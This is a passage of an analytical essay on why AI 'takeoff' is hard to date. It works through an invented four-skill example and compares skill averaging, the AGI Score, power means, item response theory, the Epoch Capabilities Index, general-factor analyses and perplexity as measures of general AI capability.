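| Recall | 1.5*t* | Year 0 | Year 2 | 2 years |
| Mathematics | 1.5(*t* − 6) | Year 6 | Year 8 | 2 years |
| Long projects | *t* − 10 | Year 10 | Year 13 | 3 years |
| Manual dexterity | 0.5(*t* − 16) | Year 16 | Year 22 | 6 years |

The order roughly follows the real one, but the dates are not forecasts. Real progress speeds up and slows down, and some skills leave little room for improvement. Arbital's example is tic-tac-toe, which people can learn to play perfectly, so no machine can be superhuman at it.

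Each skill has its own interval between human level and superhuman level, but these intervals fall at different times. AI becomes superhuman at recall in year 2, four years before it reaches human level in mathematics. It becomes superhuman at mathematics two years before it reaches human level on long projects, and superhuman at long projects three years before it reaches human level in dexterity. Recall reaches human level 22 years before dexterity becomes superhuman, and for nine of those years no skill is between the two levels.

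The formulas also give the whole skill profile in any year.

| Year | Recall | Mathematics | Long projects | Manual dexterity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −9 | −10 | −8 |
| 6 | 9 | 0 | −4 | −5 |
| 10 | 15 | 6 | 0 | −3 |
| 16 | 24 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| 22 | 33 | 24 | 12 | 3 |

Year 16 illustrates Grace's point. The system has just become at least as good as people at everything, but it is already past the superhuman line in three of the four skills, and its recall is at eight times that level.

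In year 0, dexterity is ahead of both mathematics and long projects, but it finishes last because it improves most slowly. Someone who looked only at the year 0 levels would have guessed wrong about which skill would hold the system back.

This system's four skills reach human level in years 0, 6, 10 and 16, and superhuman level in years 2, 8, 13 and 22. Pairing any start with any end gives sixteen possible takeoff intervals. Six are negative, with superintelligence arriving before human-level AI, and the other ten run from 2 to 22 years. The table gives no reason to prefer one pair over another. The system as a whole has no takeoff interval without a rule for combining the four skill levels into one, such as averaging them or using the weakest.

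The table does limit the possible dates. Before year 0, the system is worse than people at everything, and from year 16 it is at least as good at everything. Any sensible rule must therefore date human-level AI from year 0 to year 16 and, by the same reasoning, superintelligence from year 2 to year 22. Those ranges are wide enough to fit both a fast takeoff and a slow one.

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, argued from the slow progress in chess and other games that general AI would also take some time to cross the human range. If many narrow skills each cross it gradually, at different times, combining them probably won't make the overall change much faster. In the example, no skill takes more than 6 years to cross, but all four together take 22. This is compatible with her 2014 point that a machine already far ahead in most skills when it becomes human-level has little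 left to do. That point counts from when the last skill reaches human level, which leaves out most of the long, gradual takeoff measured from the first.

Grace allowed that general AI might cross the human range faster than game programs had. A commenter objected that the gap between a chess beginner and a champion comes partly from training, so it may be a poor guide to the range of general intelligence. If so, each skill's interval could be much shorter than the one for chess. Even then, the system would have one obvious start date only if its skills crossed the human range together.

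### Why a more exact human baseline would not help

"Human-level" is also vague in the way that "tall" is. In *Vagueness*, Égré (2026) treats a man of 180 cm as a borderline case, with no absolute answer to whether he is tall. People who need an answer can agree on a cutoff.

Choosing a definition could settle several of the ambiguities that Grace and AI Impacts list. They ask which humans the machine has to match, and whether it has to be as cheap as a person or can cost ten billion dollars a year. AI Impacts also imagines machines that give slightly worse haircuts but are so cheap that they replace every hairdresser. Someone could decide whether that counts as human-level hairdressing, and the decision would fix a date for that skill.

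In the invented example, if a stricter comparison group raises the human bar by one level in every skill, the system reaches it 8 months later in recall and mathematics, a year later in long projects and two years later in dexterity. If everyone instead agrees to use one named person, tested on one afternoon, all the dates in the table become exact, but the system's start date could still be anywhere from year 0 to year 16.

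Égré separates the choice of a cutoff from the choice of which qualities matter and how to weigh them, and gives "intelligent" as a word that leaves the qualities and weights open. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, examine the same problem with "healthy". Suppose Suzy has a strong heart and bad joints, while Bill has good joints and a weak heart. More precise measurements won't settle who is healthier, because the answer depends on how much hearts and joints count. With height, people may disagree about who is tall, but they can find out who is taller with a tape measure.

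People can disagree about what rating makes someone good at chess and still agree on which of two players has the higher rating. General ability combines many skills, so people can also disagree about who is more capable. In year 8 of the example, the system is at 12 in recall, 3 in mathematics, −2 in long projects and −4 in dexterity. It is better than a typical adult in two skills and worse in two, so whether it is more capable overall depends on how much weight each skill gets.

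Philosophers disagree about how to describe such cases. Some would say that the system is neither less capable than the adult nor at least as capable. D'Ambrosio and Hedden are more sympathetic to the view that it must be one or the other, though it may be indeterminate which. Neither view gives a start date for takeoff.

*A Definition of AGI*, for example, compares AI models with "a well-educated adult" across ten cognitive domains. Even with that standard, its tests found a highly jagged profile, with models doing well on knowledge and badly on long-term memory storage. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) also treats the comparison group as only part of the problem. It argues that people differ too much to provide a single standard, and that even a representative person would be good mainly at the tasks their surroundings and culture had prepared them for. It concludes that "human-level" is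 a sociological comparison and cannot define general intelligence. That may be right, but dating takeoff does not require such a definition. Comparisons with people work well for chess and become difficult when several skills have to be combined.

Arbital recommends avoiding the term "human-level", partly because it suggests a machine with a human balance of abilities, as good at conversation as at arithmetic. Using the scale separately for each domain avoids that suggestion but produces a set of dates for every domain, so anyone who wants a single takeoff interval still has to combine them. D'Ambrosio and Hedden use results from social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one group decision, and conclude that reasonable conditions will often leave more than one method of combination.

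## Averaging the skills into one score

The most familiar way to combine several skills is to average them. The average rule treats the mean of a system's skill levels as its overall level. AI becomes human-level when the mean reaches human level, and takeoff ends when it reaches the superhuman line. Bostrom did much the same when he rated a machine that reads like a ten-year-old at a computer's speed "roughly human-equivalent", except that he estimated the average instead of calculating it.

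Averaging the skills gives one number, which people can plot against time as on Bostrom's diagram. A gain in any skill raises the score, so progress shows up even while the weakest skill is stuck. Grace's machine that outdoes people at everything except judging poetry would score far above human level, which fits the effect it would have on the world.

The drawback of averaging is that strength in one skill compensates for weakness in another. The amount of compensation depends on which skills are included, how they are weighted and how each one is measured.

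### Every computable task

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoided choosing a list of skills by including every task a computer could set. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, so a chess game, an exam and a bet on two coins all qualify. The score of an agent *π* is

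Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sum runs over every computable environment *μ*. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight in the sum.

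Some environments have to get more weight than others, because nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be the wrong answer on an intelligence test.

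Specialized systems score low. Deep Blue plays superb chess but does nothing else, so its score is very low. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well, because that program can pick up simple patterns almost anywhere. They also wanted an absolute scale, because an IQ score compares a person with a group, and the comparison group for machines would change every year.

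The score is hard to use for dating takeoff, though, because nobody knows what a person would get. Legg and Hutter say this, and they suggest that people might not do especially well compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialized for human senses. The score also can't be calculated exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test.

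The weights also fall almost entirely on very simple tasks. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score. A 100-bit environment has a weight of 2^(−100), less than one part in 10^30, and the rules of chess would probably take thousands of bits to specify. An AI could therefore go from beginner to world champion at chess with almost no change in its score, unless it also got better at much simpler tasks.

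Changing the reference computer changes the weights too. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct weights that heavily favor an environment in which the agent gets zero reward forever if it departs from one chosen strategy. Weights like these can bring almost any strategy a computer can carry out arbitrarily close to the top score, and can bring AIXI, the theoretical agent that Hutter designed to be optimal, arbitrarily close to the bottom. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

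Those weights are contrived. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice among simple reference computers to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but Leike and Hutter see no answer yet to which computer is the natural one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

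Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses the score more loosely. They argue that because the score is continuous, nobody needs to say precisely where the thresholds for AGI and superintelligence lie, as long as the two are far apart and people have a rough idea of each. They say they do not mean the score literally, and they grant that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for AI that has to be useful in this one.

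Their working definitions don't use an average. AGI matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence outperforms large groups of experts on virtually every task. For scale, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on one problem with 2010 technology.

### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* takes its list of skills from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychology researchers built up from more than a century of test results. It picks ten broad abilities, gives each 10% of the total, and measures them with tests adapted from ones designed for people. The resulting "AGI Score" runs from 0% to 100%, where 100% means matching a well-educated adult. The paper scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

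| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Long-term memory storage means taking in and keeping new information, such as the name of someone met yesterday. Both models scored zero on it. The speed score is itself an average of very uneven results. Both models got full marks for reading, writing and arithmetic and zero on the other seven speed tests.

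The cap matters more for takeoff than any other design choice. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025, so nothing AI did in mathematics in 2026, including solving a Millennium Prize problem, could add a point. The cap also means that a system reaches 100% only with full marks in all ten abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, likewise reads the standard as requiring parity across the whole profile, and cautions that tests validated on people may not measure the same thing in machines.

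A system can average 100% only by scoring 100% on every skill, but at any lower average, strong skills can make up for weak ones. Planning counts for 1% of the average, so a system that could not plan at all could still score 99%.

*A Definition of AGI* warns that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage and be "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'". It recommends publishing the whole skill profile along with the total, and describes its weights as one of many possible configurations. It also explains that full marks require mastering everything on the tests, a higher bar than a college degree. Because the list of skills leaves out physical ones, a system could score 100% without being able to pick up a cup.

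Even with equal weights, the overall score depends on how the abilities are divided. Memory makes up three of the ten abilities and reasoning one. If the three memory abilities were merged into one and their scores averaged, GPT-5's overall score would rise to 65% with the same answers.

I found no published AGI Score for a 2026 model.

 

In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The paper describes the tasks and leaves the marking to people, so anyone may grade a newer model. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd informally expected GPT-5.4 with agent software to improve on GPT-5's 57%, especially in memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%. Todd also guessed that 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to test.

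### How much compensation to allow

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten scores and changes the way of averaging them. The plain average assumes that excellence in one ability can offset total failure in another. Fourati thinks this is wrong for general intelligence, because a complex system is often only as good as its weakest part. The proposed replacement is the power mean:

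*M*ₚ = ( (1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢ^*p* )^(1/*p*)

Here *s*ᵢ is the score in ability *i*, *n* is the number of abilities, and the exponent *p* sets how far high scores can make up for low ones. When *p* is 1, the formula is the plain average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which for ten scores means multiplying them together and taking the tenth root. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which gives low scores more weight. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

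The table applies this to GPT-5's ten scores, expressed as percentages of full marks. The last column repeats a thought experiment from Fourati, in which long-term memory storage rises from 0% to 30% and nothing else changes.

| Type of average | *p* | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30% for memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 57 | 60 |
| Geometric | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| Harmonic | −1 | 0 | 49 |
| Lowest score | −∞ | 0 | 30 |

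A modest gain in an ability that scored zero adds 3 points to the plain average and 54 to the geometric mean. The geometric mean is calculated from the product of the scores, so it is zero whenever any score is zero.

Fourati avoids this collapse by raising every zero to one millionth before averaging, describing that value as the smallest competence a test could detect. This gives GPT-5 a reported geometric mean of 16, although the text describes the result as near zero. The result depends on the floor. With the scores in the table, a floor of one millionth gives about 15 if full marks count as 1, and about 10 if they count as 100. (Fourati's scores for GPT-5 add up to 58 rather than 57, which accounts for the small difference from 16.) A floor of one percentage point would give 39. No test can tell a millionth of human ability from none, so the choice between these numbers doesn't reflect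 GPT-5's abilities.

Fourati's final measure averages the power means for all exponents from −1 to 1 instead of relying on a single exponent. The lowest score is a poor gauge of progress because it moves only when the weakest ability improves, and the plain average hides failures. On the final measure, GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. In support, Fourati notes that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, depending on the version, and that GPT-4 scored about 6% on a different reasoning test. This is weak evidence because it compares percentages of unlike things, for only two models, using a different test for each.

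The choice of exponent can also change which model comes first. Fourati lists results on 17 benchmarks for four models from 2025. GPT-5.1 has a higher plain average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 versus 56.5) but a lower geometric mean (39.7 versus 42.3). Much of the reversal comes from one test of understanding computer screens, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%.

Dividing the abilities more finely reveals more zeros. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning combines five narrower skills, and it scored zero on one of them, adapting to unstated rules. Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean of the five, with the same floor for zeros, would cut the 70% to 19%. The problem arises even without averaging across abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a Google DeepMind framework, keeps ten cognitive faculties separate and checks whether a system beats the median person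 in each. But each faculty contains many tasks, and the simplest approach the framework suggests is to aggregate the task scores.

Whether a high score in one skill should make up for a low score in another depends on whether the first skill can substitute for the second. Working memory can partly substitute for long-term memory. *A Definition of AGI* describes users putting entire codebases into a model's working memory to make up for its missing long-term memory. The paper calls this a "capability contortion" because it takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. But it works for shorter tasks, which a score of zero for long-term memory does not reflect. Other skills cannot substitute for each other at all. Mathematical ability, for example, cannot replace the ability to pick up a cup. An average with a single exponent misses these differences because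 it treats every pair of skills alike.

### The average rule in the invented example

The four invented skills of recall, mathematics, long projects and manual dexterity show how these choices affect the dates. Their average level in year *t* is 1.125*t* − 6.75. This average reaches human level (0) in year 6 and the superhuman line (3) in year 8.67, so takeoff lasts 2.7 years.

In year 8.67, the system's recall is at 13 and its mathematics at 4, but long projects are at −1.33 and dexterity is at −3.67. Under the average rule, this counts as superintelligence, even though two of the four skills are still below human level. The average is high only because of recall, since the other three skills average −0.33, slightly worse than a typical adult. The system does not greatly exceed people in virtually all domains.

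One remedy is to clip the levels, as Morris and colleagues do in their jaggedness index, here at ±3. Recall then stops adding to the average after year 2. The average reaches 0 in year 7.6 and 3 in year 22, when dexterity becomes the last skill to reach 3. Clipping lengthens the measured takeoff from 2.7 years to 14.4, even though each skill crosses every threshold at the same time as before.

The next table tries other reasonable choices. In every row, the four skills progress exactly as they did before.

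| How the skills are averaged | Human level | Superhuman | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Year 6 | Year 8.67 | 2.7 years |
| Recall counts twice | Year 4.5 | Year 7 | 2.5 years |
| Dexterity counts twice | Year 7 | Year 10 | 3 years |
| Dexterity left out | Year 4.75 | Year 7 | 2.25 years |
| Recall above level 3 counts half | Year 6.8 | Year 10 | 3.2 years |
| Levels clipped at ±6 | Year 7 | Year 12 | 5 years |
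| Levels clipped at ±3 | Year 7.6 | Year 22 | 14.4 years |
| Levels capped at 0 | Year 16 | Never | None |

Changing the weights mostly shifts the whole interval earlier or later. Someone could reasonably split recall into remembering facts and reading quickly, which would count it twice. Counting dexterity twice is just as reasonable, and the two choices give dates for human-level AI that are 2.5 years apart.

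The choice of units affects the average because the example fixes only two points on each scale, human level and the superhuman line. The definition doesn't specify how much better level 13 is than level 3. If each level of recall above 3 counts half as much, recall still crosses both lines on the same dates, but the average reaches the superhuman line 16 months later.

Caps have the largest effect, because an average can reach its cap only when every skill has reached it. The last skill to reach the cap therefore sets the end date if the cap is at the superhuman line, or the start date if it is at human level. The last row of the table uses the AGI Score's design, which caps skills at human level. Its average stays at 0 after all four skills reach human level in year 16, however much they improve. Such a score can't date superintelligence, which *A Definition of AGI* defines separately,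 in words.

Changing the exponent also matters. The geometric mean does not work with negative levels, so suppose the levels clipped at ±3 are shifted to run from 0 to 6, with human level at 3. The geometric mean then reaches human level in year 11.1 and the harmonic mean in year 12.4, compared with year 7.6 for the plain average. All three reach the superhuman line in year 22. But the geometric mean also depends on where zero is. If the lower clipping limit is −6 instead of −3, it reaches human level in year 9.7 instead of year 11.1.

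These figures partly support the argument in *From AGI to ASI* that thresholds don't have to be sharp. The plain average rises by more than one level a year, so two people who place human level a whole level apart would date it less than 11 months apart. The argument is weaker when a cap slows the average. With levels clipped at ±3, the average rises by only an eighth of a level a year after year 13, so lowering the threshold for the end of takeoff from 3 to 2.75 would move that date two years earlier. Either way, the argument assumes that people have already agreed on which score to use.

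Caps have changed how real systems rank, too. Researchers long tested game-playing AI on 57 Atari games, scoring each on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human player. *Agent57* (2020) compares several programs on this test. MuZero had the highest average, but when each game's score was capped at 100, it had the lowest, at 89.9, because it scored far above the human player at some games but below at six. Agent57 beat the human player at all 57, so its capped average was 100.

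Agent57 reached human level in 51 of the games within its first 5 billion frames of play. The last game, Skiing, took it 78 billion frames. The human player was close to perfect at Skiing, so even perfect play would score only about 108, which would barely raise an uncapped average. The capped average, however, could not reach 100 until Agent57 reached human level at Skiing.

### Arguing over published weights

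Defenders of the average can reply that every overall judgment of AI gives weights to different skills, and that it is better to publish those weights. In October 2025, the OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy put AGI about a decade away, while Anthropic's Jack Clark expected AI to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in many disciplines by the end of 2026 or 2027. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue that people can't compare such forecasts without a testable definition. Khoja, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, puts a 50% chance on a publicly released model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance on this happening by the end of 2030. In a later note on *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja wrote that newer models had increased that confidence.

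This is a good reply, because published weights let critics recalculate the score. Someone who thinks memory storage deserves 30% of the total, with the rest shared equally, can work out that GPT-5 would score 44% instead of 57%. But no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, which did at least as well in all ten abilities. The average is therefore a much safer basis for claims that AI is improving than for claims about when takeoff will happen.

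Khoja's forecast also depends heavily on the score chosen as the threshold. A system could score 95% and still entirely lack planning, adaptation and spatial scanning, since each is worth one point. Khoja and Hiscott write that the whole system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link, which is a reason to set the threshold at 100%.

Publishing the weights helps less with measuring the length of takeoff. To date the arrival of superintelligence, defenders of the AGI Score would have to lift its cap and decide how much credit an ability far beyond human level should earn. People have some shared sense of what full marks for an educated adult look like, but no such standard for how many points a superhuman memory is worth. In the invented example, that decision alone determined whether takeoff took under three years or more than fourteen.

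## Looking for one general ability behind the test scores

Publishing the weights behind an average lets people argue about them, but somebody still has to choose them. Another approach derives a single score from the test results themselves. If AI models that are good at mathematics are also good at coding, reading and puzzles, one number per model will predict most of its results, and nobody has to decide how much weight to give mathematics. Takeoff would also be easier to date, because skills that rise together might cross human level at nearly the same time.

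In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a general ability, *g*, to explain this. Researchers often look for *g* with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. For people, that sum typically captures 40% to 60% of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). For AI models, the share is often higher.

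### Ability and difficulty

To turn test results into a scale, researchers use item response theory. Columbia University's *Item Response Theory* describes it as a family of mathematical models that connect a trait nobody can observe directly, such as knowledge, with the answers people give. In a common version, every test-taker has an ability *C* and every question has a difficulty *D*, and both are positions on the same line. The chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them:

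*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The slope *α* sets how quickly that chance changes as ability changes. A test-taker one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time with a slope of 1 and 95% of the time with a slope of 3. The Elo formula for chess is the same curve, with the opponent's rating as the difficulty.

Suppose two AI models have taken some of three tests, all with a slope of 1.

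| | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 27% | Not taken |
| Model B | Not taken | 73% | 27% |

By the formula, a model that scores 73% on a test has an ability one unit above the test's difficulty, and a model that scores 27% is one unit below. Model A is one unit above the easy test and one below the middle test, so the middle test is two units harder than the easy one. By the same reasoning, Model B's scores imply that the hard test is two units harder than the middle one. Both models took the middle test, and B was one unit above it while A was one unit below, so B is two units more able than A.

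If the easy test is at 0, the middle one at 2 and the hard one at 4, and Model A is at 1 and Model B at 3, the formula predicts the missing results. Model A should score about 5% on the hard test, and Model B about 95% on the easy one. Real results never fit this neatly, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best.

The model's predictions depend on ability and difficulty only through the gap between them, so adding 10 to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction. Doubling them all and halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Whoever fits the model therefore has to choose a zero and a unit.

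### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to AI, using each model's average score on a whole benchmark instead of its answers to single questions. The data include 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Models that took several benchmarks link those benchmarks together, as the middle test does in the example.

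A shared scale makes it possible to compare models that no single test can distinguish. An early language model and its much better successor would both score zero on FrontierMath, while two recent models would both get nearly full marks on an old commonsense test such as WinoGrande. Ho and colleagues put WinoGrande's difficulty at 0. On that scale GPT-4 was at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

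A single number for each model predicted the scores fairly well. It accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues write that a single number cannot fully describe AI capabilities, and that they chose it for simplicity.

Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now combines 41 benchmarks. It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Its documentation describes absolute values as "meaningless by themselves", so a score has meaning only in comparison with other models' scores. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. METR's scale is easier to interpret because it ties ability to human working time. Fithian explains that the ECI can combine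 so many benchmarks because it has no such tie.

Epoch AI treats the scale as linear, so in theory going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. This depends on the S-shaped curve in the formula. Stretching the top of the scale and changing the curve to match would give exactly the same predictions, but the second gain would then count as larger than the first. So the index contains a stipulation, though a much milder one than a list of weights for human abilities.

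The index still leaves out any skill that no benchmark tests, and Ho and colleagues think their set of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Epoch AI warns in its documentation that a highly specialized model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its field.

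### How strong the common factor is

Ilić and Gignac (2024) tested for a general ability using the scores of 591 language models on 12 benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. They thought "achievement" was a better word for this factor than "intelligence", because it resembled accumulated knowledge and they found little evidence of the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

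Later analyses also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one that accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79% using July 2026 results for 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Krakauer found 90%, but with only 19 models and five benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the share is only about half. These figures come from different tests and methods, so the differences between them are weak evidence of whether AI is becoming more or less even.

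The leading factor can also account for a large share of the variation without reflecting a single ability. Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size and vocabulary go together because both increase with age. Release date can play a similar role for AI models. Zhu found that it accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Removing the trend over time reduced that factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common from about 75% to 60%. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that the dominant factor among openly available models was largely a stand-in for model size. Epoch AI likewise warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates will correlate more strongly.

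This objection matters less for dating takeoff than for psychology, because takeoff is a trend over time and anyone trying to date it wants to keep the trend. Zhu also notes that the date adjustment removes some real progress. But how far one can extrapolate the trend depends on what causes it, and Epoch AI's post describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and they rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on all of them.

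The two worlds look much the same in benchmark scores, but they imply different takeoffs. In a deep world, a jump in general ability would also raise the lagging skills, while in a contingent world, a skill that nobody works on could lag for years. The post proposes testing an unusual skill that developers have not trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what developers have trained for.

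The variation that the common factor doesn't explain gives a little support to the contingent view. Models score high on the second component in Epoch AI's data if they are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, so the post calls the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics without a similar effort there. However, the component was only borderline significant.

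Other analyses find more than a single general factor. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible factor structures using more than 4,000 open models. They chose one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, and found that gains on one benchmark can accompany losses on another. Zhu predicted models' missing benchmark scores better with three factors than with one, but the advantage was modest and reversed with some prediction methods.

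Krakauer suggests that the common factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for models released from September 2024 onwards. The earlier group had eight models and the later one had four, so this is weak evidence.

### Where people fall on the scale

Even a perfect common factor would not give a date for human-level AI, as the invented example shows. The system's level in each skill is a slope multiplied by the number of years since that skill reached human level. This is the *α*(*C* − *D*) of item response theory, where *C* is ability and *D* is difficulty. Here the ability is the year, and each skill's difficulty is the year it reaches human level, which is 0 for recall, 6 for mathematics, 10 for long projects and 16 for dexterity. Across yearly versions of the system, the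 four skills correlate perfectly and one factor accounts for all the variation, yet recall reaches human level 16 years before dexterity.

A typical adult is at level 0 in every skill, and no version of the system has that profile. The adult's place on the scale is year 0 by recall and year 16 by dexterity. The closest match by least squares is year 4.8, when the system is at about 7 in recall, −2 in mathematics, −5 in long projects and −6 in dexterity. Without recall, the closest match is year 7.9. The least-squares match is a weighted average of the dates when the system reaches the adult's level in each skill, and the skills that improve fastest count most.

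The same procedure dates the superhuman profile, which is level 3 in everything, to year 7.1. Takeoff would then last 2.3 years, and at the end the system would still be below human level in long projects and dexterity.

The factor describes how AI models differ from one another, but people differ from AI models in other ways. The scale gives each test a single difficulty, even though a test can be much harder for AI than for people, or much easier. In spring 2026, AI had long been ahead of experts on GPQA's science questions but still scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3's small games. A typical adult finds the games much easier than the science questions.

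On GPQA, the crossing date would therefore be around the end of 2024 even for experts, and earlier for a typical adult. On ARC-AGI-3, it would be September 2026 for ordinary members of the public. The *ADELE technical blog* says that tests for AI may need a different range from tests for people, just as children and adults take different tests.

Giving every test-taker several abilities instead of one would allow for both orderings. But each ability would then have its own crossing date, so the original problem would remain, though with fewer skills.

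### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should track how well their models predict text, which requires no benchmarks and could inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). He reasoned that surprising new capabilities come mainly from getting better at prediction, or equivalently at compressing data, so prediction could serve as a shared measure of general intelligence.

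A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average loss is the log-perplexity. If a model always gives the right token a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were guessing between two equally likely options.

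On OpenAI's test of internal code kept out of training, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stop at each one until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and suggested perplexity as the measure.

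Anthropic replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to basing limits on it. Loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, which comes after a model has learned to predict text. Developers can shift the number by changing how they train or test. And a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

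Kaplan's figures compare loss with Anthropic's internal capability index.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 is the best of the four at predicting text, but o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. Loss and the index are both plausible measures of general ability, but they rank these models differently because only the index reflects what happens after pretraining.

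Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports publishing the figures but finds the same gap in them. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, though the models became far more capable. It then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Dating takeoff by loss alone would miss most of the progress between 2023 and late 2025.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among openly available reasoning models with the same perplexity, ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for the leading companies, but if it does, capping perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

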